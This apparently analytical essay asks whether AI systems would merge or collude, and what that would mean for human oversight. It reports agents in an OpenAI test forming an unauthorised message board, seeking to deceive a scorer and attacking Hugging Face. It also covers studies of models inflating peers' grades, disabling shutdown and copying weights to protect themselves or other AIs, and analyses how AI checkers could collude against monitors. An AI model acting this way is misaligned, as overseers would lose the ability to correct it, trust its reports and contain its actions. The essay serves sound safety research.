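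Imitating two teachers is different from serving both their goals. Suppose a teacher that favours paperclips must choose a machine to order. It gives a 90 per cent probability to a paperclip machine, 9 per cent to a machine that makes both paperclips and staples, and 1 per cent to a staple machine. A second teacher has the opposite preferences. A student trained to minimise its average divergence from the two learns a mixture of their habits, and orders the machine that makes both only about 32 per cent of the time. A joint successor would look for the best action instead, so it would order that machine every time if doing so best served the compromise.

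Developers mostly avoid such conflicts by giving each teacher its own subject. In Solar Open 2, each question goes to only one of the twelve teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the training process has to determine which teacher is relevant, how much weight it gets and what happens when teachers conflict. The developer answers these questions in advance, whereas the parties to a merger would bargain over them. The teachers are fixed files, and they neither gain nor lose anything from the developer's choices.

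Distillation can also pass on preferences that nobody chose to include, which researchers call subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained a small model to favour a particular animal, had it write lists of numbers, and then trained other models on those lists. When teacher and student started as the same model, the student favoured the animal more than any model in the comparison group did in 97 per cent of runs. In those runs, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points.

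Earlier work, including *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), had found that this happens mainly when the two models share their starting parameters. Tang and colleagues found a much weaker effect between models with different architectures, which appeared in 14 per cent of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points. When two models swapped the roles of teacher and student, the effect could be much stronger in one direction than the other. The models in the study were very small by current standards. But if the effect also occurs in advanced AIs, a successor built by distillation could inherit more of one party's hidden preferences than the other's, and a party that understood this could use it to cheat.

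### The successor problem

An AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same problem as the people who built it. If it can't make sure the new system shares its goal, it may lose everything. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans modelled this problem and reached a surprisingly reassuring conclusion.

In Gans's model, people and AIs differ in strength, and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paperclip AI starts with no strength. If gaining strength always brings in more resources than it uses up, and the AI can do it alone, it will keep going until it has taken everything. Gans then adds two assumptions:

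1. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
2. To gain power, it needs an AI that specialises in gaining power.

An agent has a control problem with a new AI if the two have different interests, the new AI is stronger, and the new AI wants more resources than it could get from agents no stronger than its creator. An AI that specializes in gaining power meets all three conditions. It would take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power instead of making paperclips. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it never switches the specialist on.

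The paperclip AI can safely switch on a research AI that looks for better ways to make paperclips, because the research AI has no means of taking its resources. Neither AI will build one that specializes in gaining power, because that AI could take its builder's resources. Every AI then has to get its resources through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that the paperclip AI's existence can't make people worse off.

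The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Gans leaves open whether an AI could improve itself directly while staying committed to its original goal. If it could, nothing would stop it from seeking power, and the paperclip AI would take everything again.

He also considered an AI that is better than people at specifying goals and might build a specialist solely to gather resources and hand them over. Gans argued that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished, so it would refuse to switch itself off and would keep gathering power in case its creator needed more. That is plausible for a carelessly written goal, but it doesn't rule out a superintelligence writing a better one.

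A joint successor would also be stronger than either of its creators. If A and B couldn't control what it wanted, both would have the reason Gans gives for not building it. But we can't use his model to predict whether they would merge, because he assumes that agents can't form coalitions to become more powerful.

### Too little time to be sure

Gatlen raised the successor problem in a 2025 response to *AI 2027*. In that scenario, an AI called Agent-4 takes about a month to design its replacement, Agent-5, whose main goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Gatlen gives only a 7.4 per cent chance that a month would be enough to solve alignment well enough, and a 21.3 per cent chance that Agent-4 would think it had been. An AI with such doubts might hold back its best work or raise alarms about its replacement, while appearing to cooperate with the company that owns it. Gatlen gives a 58.2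 per cent chance that, if Agent-4 wasn't satisfied, its tactics would cause a delay of at least three months.

Merging Agent-5 with its Chinese rival would add more difficulties. Gatlen argues that a model's values are fused with its whole architecture, so nobody could easily extract them and put them in another system. Gatlen is about 90 per cent sure that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99 per cent accuracy. In that time, people might become suspicious, or someone might build a more capable AI that made the deal pointless.

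Gatlen calls these numbers intuitions, so the decimal places mean little. One argument is that the work might grow exponentially with the number of parameters, which would make a model twice the size far harder to read. Gilg and colleagues' probes provide some evidence against this, since they predicted preferences better in the 122-billion-parameter model than in the 27-billion-parameter one. But predicting which task a model will choose is much easier than copying its values almost perfectly.

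The AIs may not need to copy their values perfectly. Agent-4 avoids most of that work by giving Agent-5 a goal that refers to Agent-4, and leaves the details for later. Two merging AIs could likewise keep frozen copies of themselves and build a successor to work out what each would have wanted. Making the successor care about getting the answer right would still be an alignment problem, though perhaps a smaller one than copying every value.

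A superintelligence might also solve alignment, because it would be far better at research than the people who have failed to solve it so far. Kokotajlo and colleagues rely on this in their scenario. However, the systems it has to align would also be more capable, and an AI that is good at making other AIs powerful may not be good at controlling them. Gatlen expects control to be the harder skill to develop.

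Even an AI that hasn't solved alignment might build a successor if waiting is dangerous enough. Suppose A's goal gets 40 units if A stays as it is, 100 if A builds a successor that turns out to be loyal, and nothing if the successor is disloyal. If A has time to wait, it should build only if it thinks the chance of loyalty is above 40 per cent. If a rival, B, is about to overtake A and A would get only 10 units by not building, it should build if it thinks the chance of loyalty is above 10 per cent.

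Gatlen expects Agent-4 to put off building a successor until a rival's progress forces it to go ahead, whether or not it has solved alignment. B may be under the same pressure from A. The two could relieve that pressure by agreeing not to build successors until they know how to control them, provided that each can check what the other is training.

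## How do today's AI agents act together?

Developers now run thousands of AI agents at once, and some have cooperated in ways their developers did not intend. Whether this supports the argument for merging depends on why they cooperated.

Two agents on the same computer system might start sharing their work for several reasons. Their developer may have trained them to help other agents, so they do it out of habit. They may be playing a role they picked up from human writing, such as the loyal colleague or the rebellious robot. Someone may have given them the same job, or jobs with the same obstacle, so that whatever helps one helps the other. Or they may have different goals and have made a deal because each expects to get more that way than by working alone. Only this last reason would directly support the merger argument.

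These explanations lead to different predictions. A habit from shared training should weaken when the agents come from different developers. Role-play should change when the story around the task changes. Agents that cooperate because they share a task should stop once their tasks conflict. If agents are bargaining, the one with the better alternative should get better terms, as in the examples of A and B.

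### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

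Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' own messages. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a message board that OpenAI had neither built nor approved. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

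Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the way the instructions demand. An agent with one of these tasks noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service, and that it could leave text there for them to find. It started the board by asking them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents with impossible tasks tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and they soon found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive such a scorer, although OpenAI was not using one.

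The attack grew out of this work because the agents hoped Hugging Face held records that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. The AI agents classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help peers or the collective, and a participant could have several motives. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. The classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

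The agents were surprisingly well organised. One took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task but a smaller budget, then sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to wait and vetoed each other's plans. When one asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

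This system often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none of them replied. After another agent accidentally posted under the wrong name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents published keys. Signatures solve only a small part of the trust problem in a merger, because they can prove who made a promise but not whether the sender will keep it.

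Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited their actions for ethical reasons. One refused to take part. None of them tried to alert a person, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that had considered it.

### Why the agents helped each other

A shared problem explains much of this cooperation. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each agent had its own task and score, and OpenAI had not told them to work together. But one agent could pass without making another fail, and any agent could copy a trick for fooling the scorer. The paperclip and staple agents, by contrast, compete for steel, because the same steel can't be used for both products.

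Agents that used the same files could overwrite each other's work. Ownership claims and vetoes helped them manage this. These rules resemble a very simple treaty in which each party keeps its own task and agrees not to interfere with the others.

Shared training probably explains why the agents thought of cooperating. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among several agents and exchange information through an official tool. It believes some models generalised from this training. In rare cases during training, they learned to communicate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and further training reinforced the habit.

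In May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a file it couldn't reach. Agents that found such notes began to write their own. The research model behind most of the July attack was in training at the time. In one of the training runs that contributed to that model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that weren't supposed to have it, became much more common. This is OpenAI's account of its own training, and the outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose.

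Some agents also risked their own scores to help others, which is harder to explain by a shared problem alone. They volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but give the other agents information. Many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen an answer in a way they expected the scorer to penalize.

A little concern for others would be enough to explain such a choice. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing its task, and running an experiment would reduce that chance to zero but raise the chance of each of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point. Volunteering would lose 0.02 expected passes and gain 3, so the agent should volunteer if it cares about another agent's pass more than 1/150 as much as its own. If its own chance were 60 per cent, it would have to care more than a fifth as much.

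The agent that first proposed a certain kind of experiment abandoned its own ambitious version because it judged the risk to its task too high for the likely benefit. Another agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early. Others urged it to go ahead, and it finally agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The agents came closest to bargaining in these exchanges, where one asked another to give something up. But the agent that volunteered got nothing in return, whereas a party to a merger normally would. Wijk and colleagues describe agents giving away information with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and saw little sign of free-riding, which looks more like a habit of helping than a series of deals.

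The setting also mattered. OpenAI later tested how often its models would attack outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This makes a stable desire for more power a less likely explanation, though it doesn't prove that the agents were playing a role.

### Protecting another model

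On the message board, helping others often also helped an agent with its own task. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model would protect another AI when doing so conflicted with its instructions. The model had a job, such as grading the other AI's work or managing files on a server, that would lead to the other AI's shutdown if the model did it faithfully. Nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown.

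The researchers varied whether each model learned that its past dealings with the other AI had been cooperative, mixed or uncooperative. All eight models they tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other AI by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown or copying its parameters to another server. The models protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but also protected some they recognised as uncooperative.

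The highest rates are not typical. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study with seven models, in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly instead, and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal.

Models also protected themselves more when a peer was present or mentioned. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials with a peer present and 1 per cent without one. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found a similar effect in an experiment with four models. Mentioning a peer raised the rate of self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

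Dawn Song, who led the study by Potter and colleagues, told Kahn that her team did not know what caused the behaviour. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm from safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. Role-play is plausible because the scenarios take place at OpenBrain, a fictional company with the same name as the one in *AI 2027*, where an AI deceives its developer. A model that recognised the name could have been continuing that story.

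*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the results in most scenarios, but the exact rates were less reliable. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different results when they retested it.

In some of the replication's runs, the model graded a human employee instead of an AI, and the employee would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected people and AIs at rates that did not differ significantly. With only about 50 runs in each condition, the test could have missed a small difference. Still, the results fit a general reluctance to harm whoever is under review better than a special loyalty among AIs.

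Models' tendency to protect their peers doesn't clearly increase with ability either. The replication tested five Qwen3.5 models, with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, and the smaller ones tended to protect their peers more. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. If this were an early form of strategic cooperation, we would expect stronger models to do it more consistently.

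Protecting another AI is also very different from merging with it, because the two AIs don't negotiate and the other AI makes no offers or threats. The model learns about the other AI from records or a summary of past work, then decides by itself whether to protect it.

### Cooperation when interests conflict

Economists often study conflicting interests with the public goods game. Each player decides how much money to put in a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by some number r and divides it equally among all N players, including those who put in nothing. A player who contributes a dollar gets back r/N dollars from it. If r is 2 and there are three players, that is about 67 cents, so each player does best by contributing nothing. But if everyone contributed everything, they would all double their money.

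*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested three language models in ten rounds of this game, with r set to 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. Cooperation began at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and then declined, falling faster and further when the game was described in Vietnamese than in English. The language doesn't change the payoffs, so the difference can't be a calculated response to incentives. It may come from patterns in the models' training text.

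An AI might have a special reason to cooperate with copies of itself. Copies that reason in the same way from the same information will probably make the same choice. Suppose three copies each have a dollar, r is 2, and each must contribute all of it or nothing. Let q be the probability that each of the other two makes the same choice as the first. If the first contributes, it can expect

⅔(1 + 2q).

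If it keeps its dollar, it can expect

1 + (4/3)(1 − q).

Contributing is better if q is above 0.625. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to contribute, because the first copy's choice doesn't cause the others to follow. But the calculation can lead copies to cooperate without any deal, even if each cares only about its own money. So if copies cooperated more than strangers in a self-recognition experiment using this game, such as *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), we would learn little about how an AI would treat a rival that reasons differently.

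The agents on the message board paid close attention to which others had the same task. Some formed teams with agents whose task was exactly the same, and called them duplicates. Almost all the agents came from one model, so we can't tell whether they would have worked as readily with agents from another developer.

Setting prices is a closer test of the merger argument, because sellers compete for the same customers. Suppose two AI agents each run a shop, and both shops sell the same product, which costs them $6 per unit. Each agent can charge $9 or $10. Every week, 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split equally if the prices match. If both charge $10, each makes a profit of $200 a week. If one cuts its price to $9, it makes $300 and the other makes nothing. If both charge $9, each makes $150.

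Each agent could charge $10 until the other cuts its price, then charge $9 from then on. Let δ be the value of a dollar of profit next week relative to a dollar this week. Keeping the high price is worth 200/(1 − δ), while cutting it is worth 300 + 150δ/(1 − δ). The high price is at least as good if δ is two thirds or more, so two patient agents can keep prices high without exchanging a message, which economists call tacit collusion.

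High prices alone would not prove that the agents had reasoned this way. Two instances of one model might choose the same price out of habit, or because their instructions emphasised profit. A better test would be to give one shop lower costs and see whether its agent demanded a larger share of the customers.

Even real collusion would fall well short of a merger. Each agent keeps its own goal and its own shop, and the threat of lower future profits deters cheating. Like Fearon's gunslingers, two AIs that could destroy each other with a surprise attack can't rely on the threat of later punishment, because the victim wouldn't survive to retaliate.

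### Will coordination grow gradually?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, accepts that AIs will get better at coordinating. But he expects this ability to increase gradually, and he sees no reason why AIs that can't merge today should suddenly cooperate smoothly. As the AIs' ability grew, he argues, people would see power becoming more concentrated. They could notice the harm before it became extreme, and pull back if it was too great.

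Barnett also thinks people will probably hand over control of the world to AIs while AIs are still only modestly better than people at coordinating. If so, a perfectly unified coalition would become a problem only after people were no longer in charge. Until then, he expects law and trade to keep working, because even a powerful agent usually does better within a legal system than by going to war with everyone else. Some AIs might coordinate unusually well without overthrowing that system. He also questions whether AIs will automatically unite with their own copies.

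Critics reply that AIs could gradually improve at coordinating and still end up acting as a single agent. Barnett can accept this, since his argument is mainly about how much warning people would get. A more serious objection is that coordination may depend on the number of AIs as well as their skill. A developer can run millions of copies of a model and update them all together, so a large group with similar values could appear without any improvement in how AIs negotiate.

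Some critics also doubt that law would protect people for long. If human work became almost worthless, AIs might gain more by taking people's land and capital than by trading with them. One critic asked how Barnett could know that the problem of a unified coalition would be solvable after people had given up control.

An engineer in the same debate suggested stopping AIs from coordinating by blocking messages between them. Developers could keep them off shared networks, limit their memory and restrict the format of anything they send. OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents, but a service that supplied them with software still connected 1,200 of them. Stricter isolation might have worked, but it would have cut off tools the agents needed for legitimate work.

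The events before the attack support Barnett's claim that coordination grows gradually, but they give less reason to expect that people will respond. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving notes in May, and by late June they were sharing commands and credentials. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert discovered that agents were using the software service as a message board, but decided that they didn't need to stop the test. The service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI investigated again and fixed the flaws it found. When it resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand how important the messages were, and agents started a new board the next day.

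Gradual changes can also have sudden effects. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others, and the rest can easily join once one succeeds. With 100 agents, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. With 30,000, the chance is about 95 per cent, even though no agent has become more capable. On 11 July, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

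Barnett's claim is about mergers between AIs with different values, and the incident provides little evidence about such AIs. Researchers could test the claim more directly by giving agents from different developers conflicting goals, then measuring what each would give up for an enforceable share of the result. If agents became steadily better at making such deals, people would have some of the warning that Barnett expects.

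## What would merging mean for human oversight?

Many plans for keeping advanced AI under human control rely on having several AI systems. Supporters hope that the systems will check each other's work, limit each other's power, and operate under laws that also protect people. These plans depend on the systems remaining independent. A merger would eliminate the separate systems. Even without one, the systems could collude, acting together against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who may then believe they have several safeguards when they have none.

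### Checking one AI with another

Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged the engineer Eric Drexler to publish the idea that people could get trustworthy answers from untrustworthy AIs by having them check each other. Drexler set it out at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and returned to it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

Drexler objects to picturing advanced AI as a single entity with plans of its own. He would divide large jobs into tasks, as human organisations do. Suppose a country wants to rebuild its electricity grid. Several AIs would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find problems in them. People would then choose a plan, with AIs advising them. Specialised AIs would do the work in stages, to a budget and a schedule, while others monitored them and reported to people. The arrangement could perform at a superhuman level without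 anyone having to trust a particular AI.

This fails if the AIs collude, so Drexler listed the conditions that make collusion easier or harder. A few similar AIs can collude most easily if they communicate freely, observe each other's choices and deal with each other repeatedly. Collusion is hardest when there are many different AIs with little contact, each makes a single decision, and one honest member can ruin the plan. He thinks good engineering already favours the conditions that make collusion harder. A developer that wants the best plan for the grid will ask several different AIs, and one that wants stable results will use models that carry no memories from one job to the next.

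Other safety approaches need the same independence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites adversarial training, in which one AI looks for inputs that make another misbehave, and scalable oversight, in which AIs help people judge work they could not judge alone. Both may be inadequate if the AIs learn to collude unnoticed.

The value of a second checker depends on how its failures relate to those of the first. Suppose each of two checkers approves a dangerous plan with probability m. If their failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both approve it is

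m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m at one in ten, this is what would happen to 1,000 dangerous plans:

| Relation between the checkers | Dangerous plans that both approve |
|---|---|
| Unrelated failures (ρ = 0) | 10 |
| Partly shared failures (ρ = 0.5) | 55 |
| Identical failures (ρ = 1) | 100 |
| Deliberate coordination to approve | 1,000 |

One checker alone would wrongly approve 100. A second checker would catch 90 of those if its failures were unrelated to the first's, but none if it were an identical copy. Two checkers that collude are much worse than one honest checker.

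Collusion also makes approval weaker evidence that a plan is safe. Suppose one plan in a hundred is dangerous, and each of two checkers approves every safe plan and 10% of dangerous ones. If their failures are unrelated, a plan they both approve has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 1,800. If they have agreed to approve everything, it is still 1 in 100, the same as before they checked.

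Even a small risk of collusion can let through more dangerous plans than ordinary mistakes do. If the checkers have a 5 per cent chance of colluding, and their failures are otherwise unrelated, two of them will approve about 60 of the 1,000 dangerous plans on average. Adding a third lowers the average only to about 51. Even a hundred checkers could not bring it below 50 unless having more checkers also made collusion less likely.

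Drexler expects that adding checkers would make collusion less likely. Suppose each checker independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining a conspiracy, and one refusal is enough to expose it. Two checkers would then collude 81 per cent of the time, twenty about 12 per cent, and fifty about 0.5 per cent. But if the checkers are copies of one model, or all have the same reason to join, the probability could stay at 90 per cent however many there are.

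### Could the checkers make a deal?

People might end up setting AIs against each other in several ways. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes a world with many AGIs of similar ability because no developer has a significant lead. Alternatively, one developer might deliberately create several AGIs because it isn't sure that any of them shares human goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that playing AIs off against each other will stop working once they are intelligent enough. He expected that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. They could reason about each other's code and make agreements based on what they found. People couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

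In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs molecular machines, and people ask an AI that secretly wants paperclips to check the design. The designer doesn't have to know what the checker wants. It can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves a dangerous design, as long as the checker can verify the commitment. Or it could build the deal into the design as a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between them. People would then unknowingly build a joint successor for the two AIs.

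The hidden successor largely avoids the problem of faked code. The checker only has to understand the design, which is the job people gave it. It would still need to be sure that people would build the machine as designed.

Whether a checker should join also depends on what it could win. Suppose twenty checkers all have to approve a plan, and one honest report exposes everyone else. A checker gets 1 unit of value from doing its job honestly, v units if the collusion succeeds, and nothing if it fails. If each of the others will join with probability q, independently, joining is better when

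v × q¹⁹ > 1.

If success is worth twice as much as honest work, a checker must be over 96 per cent confident in each of the others. If it is worth a thousand times as much, about 70 per cent is enough. An AI with an easily satisfied goal therefore has little reason to take the risk, while one that wants as many paperclips as possible might take it on fairly weak evidence. Yudkowsky's superintelligences could also become more confident in each other by reading each other's code instead of guessing.

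In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, Drexler argued that dismissing a promising approach to safety should require something like a theorem, not just general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He accepted that some possible groups of superintelligences would contain a traitor, but doubted that people could deliberately build such a group with current training methods.

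One participant asked why developers couldn't give the AIs opposed goals. Competing for the same resources wouldn't be enough to stop them from cooperating, because two AIs that both want the universe would still prefer an even chance of getting it over being switched off together. They would have nothing to agree on only if their utility functions were exact opposites, so that every gain for one was an equal loss for the other. Yudkowsky thought producing such a pair would require far more control over AI goals than anyone has.

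A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* objects for a different reason: groups of agents usually avoid cycles of trades that lose them money, but they often fail to take gains that would benefit every member, so a group doesn't generally act like one agent. This seems right about human markets, but the paperclip and staple AIs only have to make one very valuable deal, which doesn't require them to act like one agent in everything.

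*AGI Ruin* limits its claim to systems that can verify each other's commitments, and excludes human-level intelligences. So people may be able to use AIs to check other AIs for some time before the argument applies. Drexler would use that time to have AIs design defensive equipment and test defence plans against simulated attacks. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs weak enough not to collude could achieve enough before someone built stronger ones. He also disliked training AIs to detect each other's deception, because it would teach them to think about deception.

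Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree less if we distinguish between types of arrangement. Two superintelligences debating freely in front of a human judge meet most of Drexler's own conditions for easy collusion. A large group of different AIs with little contact and no memory of earlier jobs does not meet most of them, and Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker there unless each AI can predict the others' actions without communicating with them.

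### Keeping power divided

The case for dividing power among AIs holds even if they don't check every plan. *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit research organisation, starts from the idea that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence. Millions of people and institutions together solve problems that none could solve alone, though they disagree about what is good. They can do this because they mostly deal with each other voluntarily, which means each side expects to benefit.

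The chapter proposes bringing AIs into this system instead of trying to build one AI with perfect values. Its model is the United States Constitution, whose founders did not assume officials would be good. They limited each institution's powers and set the institutions against each other, even though this made government slower. Similarly, if an AI could get more resources only by trading for them, and others could stop it from using force, people would have less reason to worry about its goals. The plan also avoids the danger that other countries might attack to stop one dominant AI before it was ready.

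The Foresight Institute recognises that this works only if each participant is small compared with the rest. An AI that is nearly as powerful as everyone else combined has much less reason to respect the system. A series of mergers could create such an AI without anyone breaking the rules. If ten AIs each hold a tenth of all resources and six agree to merge, the merged AI holds 60 per cent and the other four can no longer restrain it. The Institute also warns that AIs may be able to make binding commitments that people can't, and could cooperate better with each other than with us.

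*The Polarity Problem* introduces a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values fit those of humanity. One AGI that defeats all others is therefore good for people 10 per cent of the time. With ten AGIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

but the chance that most of them are is only about 1 in 7,000. So it matters a great deal how much one aligned AGI can do among nine others.

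If human oversight can expose a conspiracy among AGIs, having ten of them is much better than having one. Suppose each AGI has an independent 10 per cent chance of serving people's interests, and the ten divide resources equally, each spending its share on its own goal. People's interests then get a tenth of the resources on average, the same as with one AGI, but the outcomes are less extreme. People have a 65 per cent chance of getting something, instead of a 10 per cent chance of getting everything. If additional resources bring diminishing returns, that could be much better for them.

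A merger might preserve this benefit if the aligned AGI kept a bargaining weight in the successor. But if the goals were linear, the aligned AGI could still end up with nothing, as the staple agent did earlier. The calculation also assumes that each AGI is aligned or misaligned independently of the others. If developers all use the same flawed training method, the ten AGIs might be either all aligned or all misaligned, and people would be back to a 10 per cent chance.

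### Laws that protect people

Robin Hanson has argued that people should care less about what AIs want and more about whether they obey the law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would probably look for a place where they could earn a living and nobody would rob or kill them. They would care much less about how its inhabitants answered a values survey.

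Hanson thought the same reasoning applied to robots. As long as they are not much more capable than people, we should want them to be productive partners who settle disputes in court. Once they are vastly more capable, living among them would be like retiring abroad. Retired people have few skills to sell, but they can live well on their savings if the law protects their property. For that protection to last, the robots would have to use the same law among themselves, which would give them their own reasons to maintain it.

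Suppose people own 2 per cent of the world's wealth, and twenty AIs own 4.9 per cent each. If the AIs seized everything people have, each would own 5 per cent. But the seizure would weaken the rules that protect the AIs from one another. If it raised an AI's chance of losing everything by more than 2 percentage points, that AI would be better off leaving people alone.

AIs that merge would lose this reason to keep the law, as Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. A merged AI could take the 2 per cent without worrying about what the other nineteen would do next, because they would no longer be separate. Dai concluded that if AIs are likely to be able to merge, trying to preserve human institutions for the protection they offer would probably be futile.

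The AIs might take from people even without merging. They could agree on a law that protects only those strong enough to retaliate. Taking from people would then set no precedent for taking from another AI, so it could add almost no risk for the AIs. Human societies have often enforced property rights among some groups while denying them to others. Hanson's argument therefore requires that AIs remain separate and that they can't easily rewrite the law to exclude people.

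One reader of *Prefer Law to Values* agreed that law is valuable but objected that such laws "must include effective ways to prevent centralized power." That may be the best way to combine Hanson's view with Dai's. A legal system that protects people would have to limit voluntary mergers between AIs, even though a law based purely on consent would allow them.

The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AIs, and every system those AIs created, would always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson later considered it easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, and to use the law to enforce those contracts. People have long experience with contracts like these. But someone must be strong enough to enforce them, and there might be no one with that power over an AI that had merged with its competitors.

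### The price of remaining correctable

Dai's other concern was about corrigible AIs. People may want such an AI because they can fix mistakes in its goal after switching it on. But another AI may be reluctant to merge with it for the same reason.

Take AIs A and B from earlier, which have 40 and 60 units alone and could produce 130 together. In the merger, B's goal would get 78. Now suppose that A is corrigible, and that its overseers would keep their authority over the successor. Let k be the probability that they remove B's goal from it before it has done anything for B. B gains only if

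78(1 − k) > 60,

so k must be below about 23 per cent. A could offer B a larger share to make up for the risk. But A can't offer more than 90 units without doing worse than it would alone, so no deal works if k is above one third. If the overseers gave up their authority to reassure B, the merger could go ahead, but the successor would no longer be corrigible.

Dai concluded that any approach to AI safety that aims to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. How much this matters depends on what the others gain by merging. Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, have 40, 30 and 30 units of resources. If B and C merge and increase their combined total by 30 per cent to 78, A's share falls from 40 per cent to about 34. A can tolerate that in a peaceful economy, where it can still trade with the merged system. In a war, it would face one opponent with almost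 twice its resources instead of two smaller ones.

Three arrangements could reduce the disadvantage. Two corrigible AIs could merge if their overseers agreed on who would control the successor, though rival companies or governments might find this hard. A corrigible AI could also sign a treaty instead of merging, as Elara-3 does. And if every country required powerful AIs to be corrigible, a corrigible AI would have no competitors that could merge more freely. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because a developer could gain an advantage by secretly ignoring it.

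People might struggle to build a corrigible AI. *AGI Ruin* argues that corrigibility conflicts with pursuing almost any goal, for the reason Omohundro gave with his chess robot. MIRI tried and failed to write a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. Yudkowsky compared training such an AI to teaching a system that 222 + 222 = 555 after it has mastered arithmetic. The system might learn the exception and still go wrong on new problems.

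Drexler sees less of a problem, because sensible plans always include ways to revise them. In his example of an organisation made of many AIs, people can change the budget or cancel the next stage. This is a good answer if the AIs only perform the tasks people give them. If an AI has a long-term goal of its own, it might not accept a revision even if the plan allows for one.

### Rules for many agents

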